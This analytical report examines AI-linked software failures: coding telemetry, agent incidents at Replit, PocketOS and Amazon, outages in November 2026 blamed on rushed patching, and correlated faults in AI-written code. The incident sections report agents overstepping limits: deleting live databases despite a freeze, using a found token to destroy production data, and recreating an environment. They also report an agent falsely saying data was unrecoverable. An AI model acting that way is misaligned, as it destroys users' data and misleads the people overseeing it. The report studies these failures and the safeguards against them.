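Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, uses records from 22,000 developers' tools instead of the developers' opinions. Its *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* includes much worse results from 2026. Incidents per pull request (a proposed set of changes to the code) rose by 242.7%. The median time pull requests spent in review rose by 441%, yet 31% more of them were merged without review.

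Faros describes this as a tripling of the probability that a change causes an incident, which overstates what it measured. *AI Engineering the Acceleration Whiplash*, the company's fuller report, acknowledges that the figure is a ratio and that one pull request can be linked to several incidents. Pull requests also became 51% larger. If incidents rise in proportion to the size of a change, incidents for a given amount of code would have risen by a factor of about 2.3 instead of 3.4.

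*The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* gives the same 242% rise alongside a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. If both figures were totals for the same teams, those teams would now be merging less than half as many pull requests, yet Faros reports that output went up. Perhaps the 242% figure is an average of each team's ratio, in which case a few teams with very few pull requests could dominate it.

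CircleCI, which sells automated testing, has some evidence that the early problems were partly temporary. *The new reality of software delivery* (CircleCI, 2026) found most teams falling behind early in the year as they produced more code than they could test and combine. By August, the main copy of teams' code was passing its tests more often, after a five-year low, and teams were fixing it sooner, according to *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026). These tests run before release, so better results don't necessarily mean fewer outages.

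### Projects that adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined the code of 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The researchers dated each adoption by when a Cursor settings file first appeared in the project's public history. Most adoptions happened between August 2024 and March 2025.

The researchers then picked 1,380 projects that had been similarly active over the previous six months but showed no sign of using Cursor. They compared how much the two groups changed, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a scanner's warnings rise from 100 to 150 in a project that adopts Cursor, and from 100 to 115 in a similar project that doesn't. Warnings in the first project would probably have risen to about 115 anyway, so the estimated effect of Cursor is about 30% more warnings (150 ÷ 115 ≈ 1.3).

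That was the average effect they found. The code also became 41% more complex. Both increases lasted, but the gain in speed did not. Projects added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the advantage was gone after two months. More code naturally brings more warnings, but complexity rose even after the researchers accounted for the pace of development.

Matching projects on their past can't fully correct for self-selection. A team may adopt Cursor because it is about to build something large, which would have added code and warnings whatever tool it used. Half the projects had three contributors or fewer, so the results may not apply to a bank or a utility. He and colleagues counted warnings rather than failures, and the AI models involved are now old.

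CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, examined 470 open-source pull requests and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written ones as in the human-written ones, according to Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*. An "issue" can be much less serious than an outage, and people may give AI different tasks from the ones they do themselves.

### Replit, July 2025

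In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, spent several days building an application with an AI agent from Replit. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day he discovered the agent had deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to make any more changes without explicit permission.

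The freeze was only a written instruction to the agent. The agent could still change the live database, and no separate mechanism blocked the command.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he restored it himself, according to Fortune (2025). California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups and would refund Lemkin. Replit also began automatically separating test databases from live ones and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

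News reports emphasized the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A language model produces this kind of explanation after the event, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused the deletion. The agent had also just been wrong about the backups, which is another reason to doubt its account.

### Cursor and Railway, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, an agent in Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into mismatched login details. According to founder Jer Crane in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

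To delete the volume, the agent needed an access token, which works like a password for programs. It found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data. The agent assumed that the volume belonged only to the test system, but it held the live database. One command deleted the database and its backups, which Railway stored in the same volume.

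The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars and the offices had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane helped his customers rebuild the missing records from payment histories, calendars and emails.

In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab says the company later recovered everything from PocketOS's database and that it keeps separate disaster backups at another site. He disputes Crane's claim that Railway offered no tokens with narrower powers, but concedes that its setup process made it easy to create one with too much access. Railway already gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions made by programs took effect at once. The company has since extended the 48 hours to those as well.

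This kind of loss can also happen without an AI agent. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), a post on Railway's help forum that doesn't mention AI, a customer describes deleting the wrong volume with the same command on April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS loss. The customer had intended to delete a volume, whereas nobody had asked the agent at PocketOS to delete anything. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent.

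### Amazon, December 2025 to March 2026

Amazon and the press agree on much of what happened in the company's outages but disagree about whether AI was to blame. In December 2025, engineers at AWS let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a system that shows customers their costs. According to the Financial Times, which cited four people familiar with the matter, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. Employees told the paper that agents had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the changes hadn't needed a second person's approval, though they normally would have.

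Amazon replied that the cause was user error, a misconfigured access role, and that the same thing could happen with any tool. It said the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and that no customers had asked about it. Even so, it began requiring a second person's review for access to live systems.

Amazon's explanation is compatible with the Financial Times account, because the deletion required both overly broad permissions and an agent that used them. Since an agent was operating the system, this was an AI-linked failure even if the engineer was also at fault. The newspaper also reported an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon denied that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

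The outages of March 2026 were larger. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times article, reports that Amazon's shopping site and app failed for almost six hours, which the company attributed to a faulty software deployment. It was one of four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, describes an internal document, prepared for a meeting, that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed that reference before the meeting.

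Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company says the cause was "unrelated to AI", because its systems should have limited the damage from the engineer's mistake.

That goes too far, since the AI tool's advice led to the mistake. But the deleted line is weak evidence against Amazon, because somebody may have removed it either to protect the company or because it was wrong. Amazon hasn't said which incident involved the bad advice, so nobody outside the company can tell whether AI contributed to the six-hour outage.

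### Why small mistakes did so much damage

In all three cases where an agent acted directly, it had permission to destroy something its task didn't require it to touch. At Replit and PocketOS, work on a test version could also reach live data. PocketOS's ordinary backups disappeared along with the original data.

Human approval failed in different ways. Lemkin demanded it but had no way to enforce it, and the engineer at AWS could skip it. Another programmer, Alexey Grigorev, lost a live website and its database after letting Claude Code both plan and carry out changes, and later wrote that he had "over-relied" on the agent. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were becoming so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

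A rough calculation shows how much these safeguards matter. Suppose a company gives agents a million tasks a year, and in one task in 10,000 the agent tries to delete something important. With no safeguards, the company suffers 100 losses a year. Now suppose that narrow permissions block 90% of those attempts, a reviewer catches 80% of the rest, and separate backups make 95% of the remaining deletions harmless. That leaves one loss every ten years:

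100 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.1 per year

A model that made a tenth as many mistakes would still cause ten losses a year at a company without safeguards. The calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently, but they may not. A reviewer who trusts the backups may stop reading carefully, and a token with full access can defeat both the permissions and the backups, as one nearly did at PocketOS.

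The incidents therefore support Narayanan and Kapoor's view that limiting AI's access and making its actions reversible can contain its mistakes. In these incidents, companies added those protections after something went wrong, even though the methods are decades old.

### Surveys about outages

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports on a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies, conducted in July and August 2026. Of these leaders, 81% said their organization had had an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Undo, which published the survey, sells debugging software and so benefits if companies worry about bugs.

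The main problem is that the question asks whether a company has had at least one incident. A large company makes so many changes that the answer will usually be yes, even if AI is very reliable. Suppose each company released 10,000 AI-written changes in six months, and each change had a 1 in 6,000 chance of causing an incident. About 81% of the companies would then have had at least one, which matches the survey. If human-written changes were twice as likely to cause an incident, 96% of companies releasing 10,000 of those would have had one. The 81% figure is therefore compatible with AI having halved the failure rate.

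The survey's wording also lets each leader decide what counts as "linked" to AI. A more useful finding is that 35% of AI-generated code reached live systems before engineers fully understood it, though this is presumably the leaders' estimate. Code that engineers don't fully understand may take longer to repair, which would make outages longer even if they were no more frequent.

The OECD's *AI-Generated Code Increases Engineer Workload and Software Defects in Japan* reports that 78.6% of 322 IT engineers surveyed in Japan had experienced defects caused by AI-written code. This is weak evidence of a change, because almost any engineer who uses AI for long enough will see a defect, just as almost any engineer has seen one in a colleague's code. Nearly 90% also said they had more code to review, which is better evidence because the engineers were comparing their work now with their work before.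 The OECD's summary doesn't name the survey's sponsor or give the wording of its questions.

The OECD published this summary in its AI incident monitor, where an automated system classified the survey as an "AI incident". Anyone estimating how often AI fails by counting entries in such a database should check that the entries describe actual failures.

### How large the losses were

None of the reports mentions a death or injury. Lemkin and PocketOS got their data back, and AWS received no customer inquiries about its December outage. PocketOS's customers lost a weekend's work and some business. Even if 1,000 rental companies had each lost $10,000, the total would have been $10 million, or 1% of the threshold for a large loss.

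Amazon's six-hour outage is the only one that could have come close. The company's sales outside its cloud business are around $600 billion a year, or about $410 million every six hours on average. Many shoppers would have come back later, so the actual loss was probably much smaller. AI also may not have contributed to the outage at all.

These incidents are a poor guide to how many others there have been. Lemkin and Crane chose to publish their stories, and the Amazon cases came out through leaks. Companies have little reason to announce a small failure. A company would find it hard to hide an outage costing $1 billion, but it might be able to hide that AI was involved.

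### Data that would settle the question

To find out whether AI raises the failure rate per change, researchers would need a record of every change, not only the ones that failed. The record would have to show how much of each change AI wrote, how large the change was, what kind of system it affected, who reviewed it, and whether it caused an incident. Without the size, a rise in incidents per change might mean only that changes had grown, as they did in Faros's data.

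Self-selection would still be a problem if engineers gave AI the easy jobs. A company could avoid this with a controlled trial that randomly chooses which changes engineers make with agents. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the change failure rate from 5% to 6%, it would need about 8,200 changes in each group. It would need more if failures cluster within teams, but a large company could still run the trial.

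Most of those failures would be minor. To learn about large losses, companies would also have to record how many customers each failure reached and how long it lasted, since AI could cause fewer failures overall while making the worst ones harder to stop.

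## The November 2026 outages and the rush to patch

Between November 12 and 18, 2026, Microsoft's email service, American air traffic control, several of the largest US banks, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple had serious outages. None of these companies or agencies has called its outage an attack. There is some evidence that AI contributed to the NSA and bank outages by finding security flaws faster than staff could test the repairs. The evidence is much weaker for the Microsoft and air traffic outages, which probably cost the most.

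### Five failures in a week

At 16:20 UTC on Thursday, November 12, late morning in New York, most users of Exchange Online lost access to their mailboxes. Exchange Online is Microsoft's email service for organizations, and parts of Teams, SharePoint and other Microsoft 365 products depend on it. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, which summarizes Microsoft's final report, the disruption ended at 16:10 UTC on Friday, after 23 hours and 50 minutes. Some customers recovered sooner. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, writes that his email began arriving again after nearly 18 hours.

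On Friday the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted flights across the country. This was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of September 11, 2001, according to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026).

The next week, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages, and Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay failed. On Tuesday, November 17, the NSA's internal network for classified communications began failing intermittently. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency closed its headquarters to most employees by that evening. The NSA staggered arrivals the next day because logins put the most strain on the network. By November 20 the network appeared to be working again, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified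 communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### How Microsoft's email service failed

Connections to Exchange Online pass through computers called gateway servers. In July, Microsoft installed a Windows fix made only for these servers, and the fix contained a latent defect. In *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, Constantin (2026) describes the defect as lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared piece of data while others wait. Under heavy load, so many tasks were waiting that servers ran out of processing power and memory and stopped responding.

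The problem is worse on newer machines, which have more processor cores and so run more tasks at once. Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but mostly on weaker machines with fewer cores. The fix then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the final report of November 20, lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from Teams had moved onto the Exchange Online gateways, and North American use was at its daily peak. The preliminary report five days earlier had attributed the loss of nearly 14% of capacity to an unrelated fault the day before. Microsoft says its servers would normally have handled all three conditions at once.

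To see how these conditions could combine, suppose 100 servers share 7,000 requests a second, and the defect freezes any server that gets more than 100 a second.

| Change | Requests per second | Working servers | Requests per server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary load | 7,000 | 100 | 70 |
| 14 servers go out of use | 7,000 | 86 | 81 |
| Teams traffic arrives | 8,000 | 86 | 93 |
| Peak hours begin | 8,550 | 86 | 99.4 |
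| One server freezes | 8,550 | 85 | 100.6 |

After the first server freezes, every other server is over the limit. With all 100 servers in use, each would have received about 86 requests a second, and none would have frozen.

Automatic rerouting made the real outage much larger. When a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to healthy servers. That is the right response when one machine has broken, but here it triggered the same defect in the healthy servers. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which reprints the preliminary report. Barriers that should have kept the failure within one region didn't work.

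Recovery was slow because waiting traffic swamped each server as soon as it restarted. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change couldn't quickly remove one that was several months old. Engineers instead wrote an update that restored the code's earlier behavior, and they began installing it at 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the outage started.

Like the leap-year fault in the card-payments example, this defect could pass through a staged rollout unnoticed unless one of the stages included the newer machines under very heavy load.

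The outage also weakened customers' defenses against attackers. Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026) quotes a Neowin article on the final report, which found that a feature that removes malicious emails after delivery ran late. Some emails to consumer accounts inactive for more than 30 days never arrived.

Microsoft insists that AI did not cause the outage, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The final report's explanation makes sense without any AI involvement. But Microsoft could truthfully deny that AI was the cause even if a coding tool had written part of the July fix, since it might reasonably blame its testing instead.

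### A router in Arkansas

The official explanation of the ground stop became more specific over the next two and a half weeks. On November 13, the FAA cited "extraordinary circumstances and reasons of safety" and reported radar and radio-frequency outages. *What caused the FAA ground stop?* (Boggs, 2026) reports that on November 14, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a fault during routine maintenance in a router, a device that directs data between networks.

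Technopolis News' *Routine fiber upgrade blamed for nationwide US flight ground stop* (2026) adds that a contractor, L3Harris, was replacing copper wiring with fiber-optic cable at a remote site. Officials did not yet know whether a technician had made a mistake or the router was defective.

Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, described the latest finding in testimony to a House committee on December 1. Technicians had tried and failed to install the router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21. They returned on November 13 and had trouble configuring it because of a flaw in the fiber-optic line. Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of messages that spread through the FAA's network and disrupted radar and communications at 17 of the 22 regional centers that direct high-altitude flights.

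L3Harris blames an "incompatibility" between two types of router and has asked the manufacturer to change the software. President Trump blames the age of the whole air traffic control system. Each explanation suits whoever gives it, since the administration wants $50 billion for the FAA and L3Harris would rather not blame the installation. But the incompatibility, the aging system and the installation could all have contributed. A careful technician might have stopped when the router wouldn't configure properly, and in a better network one device in Arkansas would not have disrupted most of the country's control centers.

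The accident fits Perrow's idea of tight coupling well, but not the claim that AI caused it. The FAA denies that AI was involved, and Bedford describes a failed hardware installation rather than a hurried security repair.

### From 170 repairs a month to 1,400

The bank and NSA outages have a more plausible link to AI. Security staff use AI models to search their own systems for vulnerabilities, then rush to install fixes (patches) before attackers find the same flaws with similar tools.

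Microsoft's monthly security update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, a record, up from about 170 a year earlier. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes these figures from The Wall Street Journal.

These are counts of flaws, not separate downloads, so a customer doesn't have to install eight times as many updates. But each update contains far more changes, any of which could break something. Suppose each repair has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disrupting an important system at a particular bank. With 170 repairs a month, the bank has about a 1.7% chance of a disruption each month, or 18% over a year. With 1,400, the chance is about 13% a month and 81% a year, even though each repair is no riskier than before.

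Bank of America disclosed in October that it had 1,000 contractors and 3,000 of its own staff patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a CNBC report cited in *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). More people can test and install more repairs, but they can also change more systems at once. If two teams each test a repair alone, neither team finds out what happens when the bank installs both.

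Amit Shah, who runs the company InstaLILY AI, told Forlini that AI can find a vulnerability in seconds without identifying what else the repair will break. The person who approves the repair may not know this. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said that staff don't always have time to test every update fully, because there are so many updates and attackers can exploit known flaws.

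### Why a careful company might hurry

A company may have good reason to skip some testing. Suppose a bank's update has a 1% chance of causing an outage if the bank tests it for 14 days, and a 5% chance if the bank tests it for two. Until the bank installs the update, attackers have some chance each day of breaking in through the flaws it fixes. The table compares a daily chance of 0.1% with a daily chance of 1%, which attackers might reach with better AI tools.

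| Daily chance of a break-in | Days of testing | Break-in before the update | Outage from the update | Sum of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14 | 1.4% | 1% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 0.2% | 5% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 14 | 13.1% | 1% | 14.1% |
| 1% | 2 | 2.0% | 5% | 7.0% |

If a break-in and an outage would do equal harm, the bank should test for 14 days when attackers are slow and two days when they are fast. Switching to two days halves its total risk but makes an accidental outage five times as likely.

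Hurried patching can therefore make accidents more common, and more likely to come before a large attack, even when everyone involved behaves sensibly.

A staged rollout would be better for the bank than either option, but it is harder for a system that has to change all at once, such as a shared database.

### What officials confirmed

There is good evidence that a repair caused the NSA outage, but the claim that AI had found the flaw needs separate evidence. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, publicly attributed the outage to maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language that many websites use. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* reports that Clayton and several other sources traced it to patches for PHP vulnerabilities. The NSA called the work "routine maintenance", according to ABC News' *Classified communications network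 at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026).

The second claim is less certain. On November 18, Matishak wrote that it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the vulnerability. According to a Washington Sun report that Stanciuc described the same day, bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that rushed repairs of AI-found flaws had caused that week's outages. The report relies on three unnamed people familiar with private conversations, who said the repairs had temporarily overwhelmed the systems.

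A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, went further on the record, telling Forlini that botched patches had contributed to the NSA outage and to "banking outages". This is better evidence than an anonymous account, but the two may not be independent. Warner's office could have learned about the patches from the same conversations with Congress that the Sun's sources described.

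The banks also have a reason to prefer this explanation, because customers and regulators may forgive a bank that was rushing to block attackers using AI more readily than one that made an ordinary mistake. An account from the banks' engineers, with the time of each repair and the system it broke, would be much more convincing than a spokesperson's summary.

If the reports are right, the NSA and bank outages are only very loosely linked to AI, like the router maker's hurried repairs in the invented example.

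### Competing explanations

Administration officials say the outages were not connected. They and Warner could both be right, because a large rise in patching can cause outages at organizations that share no software and made no common mistake, just as a cold winter can cause many unrelated car accidents. In that case, nothing would have spread from one bank to the NSA, but AI would still have made both failures more likely, as Warner says.

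The cluster may also have been mostly a coincidence. After the Microsoft and FAA failures, reporters had a reason to cover outages that they would usually have ignored. If outages serious enough to make national news happen at random ten times a year, the chance of five or more in a particular week is about 1 in 500,000. But if 100 a year are large enough to make the news when reporters are looking for them, a week with at least five happens about twice a year. Parametrix found that about 300 technology companies report an interruption on a normal workday, which suggests that reporters would have plenty of smaller outages to find.

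Another explanation is that AI wrote the faulty code. Tangermann (2026) points out in *The NSA’s Internal Computer System for Sharing Highly Classified Information* that AI-generated code often contains errors, which staff can easily miss when managers push them to use AI. Marcus had made a related argument after the CrowdStrike outage. AI could also contribute by eroding the expertise engineers need to repair a system.

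These worries are reasonable, but they explain little of what officials and companies have described. Microsoft's July fix is the most obvious candidate for AI-written code, but the company denies that AI was to blame. Microsoft recovered slowly, but the backlog of traffic and the age of the defect explain that without assuming any loss of expertise. At the FAA, a technician reportedly made the mistake of forcing an installation.

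Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, did blame AI when he spoke on Fox News on November 16. His evidence was that he had "talked to one guy in the tech industry", who told him that older software isn't designed to work as fast as AI. That is much weaker than Clayton's statement about PHP, which named a specific cause.

The table applies the two AI explanations to each outage.

| Outage | Reported cause | Hurried repair of AI-found flaws | Faulty AI-written code |
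|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | a latent defect in a July fix, triggered by heavy load | unlikely, because the fix had run for over three months | possible, but Microsoft denies that AI was the cause |
| FAA | a router forced onto a flawed line | very unlikely | very unlikely |
| Banks | botched patches, according to Warner's office | likely | no direct evidence |
| NSA | patching of PHP vulnerabilities | likely, if AI found the flaws | no direct evidence |
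| Apple | unclear | unclear | unclear |

Microsoft's failure could still be indirectly connected to the growing number of repairs. A company that fixes hundreds of flaws a month may have less time to test each fix on its newest machines. But Microsoft says it tested on the wrong hardware, a mistake that could happen at any company in any year.

### What the outages cost

The ground stop may have cost airlines several hundred million dollars. Technopolis News puts canceled flights at more than 8,200. In the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, Delta canceled 7,000 flights and had a net loss of about $500 million, or roughly $71,000 per flight. At that rate, 8,200 cancellations would cost about $590 million. Airlines' actual losses could be much lower, because Delta recovered unusually slowly in 2024. The estimate also excludes passengers' losses.

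Microsoft's outage could easily have cost more. If 50 million workers each lost half an hour of work worth $40 an hour, the loss would be $1 billion. Many people probably caught up later or communicated another way, while others lost most of a working day. Slashdot reported on November 16 that the email outage had led to chlorine gas poisoning at a German theme park.

The week may well have included an accidental loss of more than $1 billion, but the most likely candidate is Microsoft's outage, which has no established link to AI. The evidence linking the bank outages to AI is stronger, but their cost is harder to estimate because a customer who can't open a banking app for three hours usually makes the payment later, while one who misses a house purchase may lose thousands of dollars.

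### Whether the surge will pass

Steinhauer told Forlini that he expects the number of vulnerabilities found and patched to rise to a peak, then fall as companies fix the underlying problems in their software. He compares patching to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. His forecast is about hurried patching and does not offer another explanation for the outages.

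Whether he is right depends on how quickly new flaws replace old ones. Suppose a company's software contains 20,000 flaws that AI can find, and the company fixes 1,400 a month. If new code adds no flaws, the company finishes in just over 14 months. If new code adds 1,000 a month, the company needs more than four years, and if it adds 1,400, the company never finishes.

Two trends work against him. Companies are producing much more code, and in tests even leading agents still write a good deal of insecure code. Stronger models may also find old flaws that today's models miss, which would start another surge just as the first one ended. But AI could also test repairs, and proofs like those for the 123 libraries could remove whole classes of defect from new code.

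Nikesh Arora, who runs the security company Palo Alto Networks, agrees that a "deluge of patches" caused some of the outages but sees "no silver bullets". His company sells protection against the attacks he warns about, so he has some interest in the problem lasting. Microsoft's monthly totals are a simple way to test Steinhauer's forecast. If the totals fall well below 1,400 during 2027 and stay there after stronger models come out, the surge was probably temporary.

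## Whether AI-written systems will fail together

Different AI models often make the same mistakes, and in direct tests on code, their programs failed together more often than chance would predict. Programs written by people do this too, and nobody has measured whether AI has made shared failures more common in the software that companies run.

The CrowdStrike outage spread because millions of computers ran one supplier's product, but systems without a shared supplier could also fail together if their code contains the same mistake. Suppose 50 banks each ask a coding agent for a routine that handles dates, and 30 of them get code with the same leap-year fault. All 30 would reject payments on February 29, even though the banks buy nothing from each other and no two routines are identical.

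AI-written programs could all be different and still contain the same mistake. This differs from what engineers call a software monoculture, in which many organizations depend on the same software. Programmers created a similar problem without AI before 2000, when thousands of organizations had separately chosen to store years as two digits and each had to repair its own programs.

A shared defect makes organizations fail together only if something triggers it everywhere at once, such as a particular date. The patient search that can't handle an apostrophe would fail at one hospital at a time, whenever a nurse looked up someone named O'Brien.

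### Why a small overlap matters

Engineers call a correlated failure within one system a common-cause failure. Suppose a plant has two backup channels for shutting it down, and each fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures are unrelated, both channels fail only once in every million times.

If a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both channels, these shared failures happen once in 10,000 demands. The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million demands, so they barely change the total. The pair then fails about 100 times as often as in the first calculation, and a third channel with the same weakness would hardly help.

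More reliable channels can still fail together more often if they share more of their failures. If two AI-written channels each failed once in 2,000 demands, and half of those failures were shared, they would fail together about once in 4,000 demands.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed protecting critical systems with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested for this independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

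Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote another 18. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. The program was part of a simplified anti-missile system that read radar data, checked 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decided whether to launch an interceptor.

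Knight and Leveson first required each version to pass 200 random tests, using a different set for each so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every version on a million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs for each input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Six of the versions never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

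About half of the faults involved more than one version, and the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all appeared in versions from both universities. One of them came from checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of those cases. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get the same parts wrong.

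Algirdas Avižienis, a pioneer of the method, and several of his former students objected that this was casual classroom programming and that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever the critics had published failure rates. They also pointed out that a NASA-led group had found dependent failures in programs developed much as the critics recommended.

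Extra versions did reduce failures in the experiment. In their reply, Knight and Leveson give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single versions and 0.00004 for groups of three, a reduction of about 94%. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, concluded that several versions running in parallel are significantly better than one good version, especially where failure is expensive. Knight and Leveson objected to relying on the method for extreme reliability, such as the one failure in a billion hours that American regulators expect of critical aircraft systems.

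### The same wrong answers

AI models learn from much of the same public text, so their mistakes could be even more alike than those of students on opposite sides of a country. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even from different companies.

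Asking more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer and could outvote those that were right.

People would also agree on some wrong answers, because multiple-choice questions often include a tempting one. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a rough comparison from forecasting. Three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3. But forecasts and multiple-choice questions are poor guides to code, since a program can be wrong in far more ways than an answer to a four-option question.

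### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding tools running 23 models. Each combination wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those ran on a million inputs without failing. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently.

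The most common mistake was again geometric. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For some triangles, a smaller circle can contain all three points, so these programs gave the wrong answer.

The largest group of programs to fail together was bigger among the agents' programs than among the students'. Of the 21 agent programs that ever failed, 16 failed on exactly the same inputs, while no input broke more than eight of the students' programs. The figure of 16 follows from the pair counts, because the 21 programs form 210 pairs, and both programs had identical failures in 121 of them, which is possible only if 16 programs all failed on the same inputs. The agents' joint failures were about four times the chance level, compared with ten times for the students, but this measure counts an input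 that breaks two programs the same as one that breaks 16.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems. They compared the number of tests that both programs in a pair failed with the number expected by chance. If one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five, they would share one failure on average by chance (6 × 5 ÷ 30). On ordinary inputs, about two thirds of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. Some of this overlap arises because certain tests are harder for everyone, including human programmers.

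The overlap was larger on extreme inputs, such as the largest a problem allowed. This matters for large accidents because ordinary use and testing have usually already exposed the defects that ordinary inputs trigger.

A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which is 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible improvement.

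In this test, stronger models shared fewer failures with other models, the opposite of what Kim and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the weaker models all made the same simple programming errors, which the stronger ones avoided. Neither group tested the leading models of late 2026, so it isn't clear whether better models will make shared faults more or less common.

### Packages that don't exist

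Many programs use packages, ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry. AI models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave about 40,000 programming prompts to each of five models and found that 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages they mentioned were invented.

The models invented 2,282 different package names, and 104 of these came from all five models. On average, two models' lists overlapped by about 22%. Churilov suggests that every model may have learned the same mistake from tutorials that call a package by an informal name.

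An attacker can register an invented package name, fill the package with malware and wait for programmers to install it. Within about six months, somebody had registered roughly 1% of the names, at least one of them with malware. The invented names are a minor cause of accidents, because trying to install a package that doesn't exist normally produces an error at once, but they are more useful as evidence of how much different models' mistakes overlap. Models from four companies made some identical errors, but only about 5% of the names appeared on every model's list.

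### When AI reviews AI

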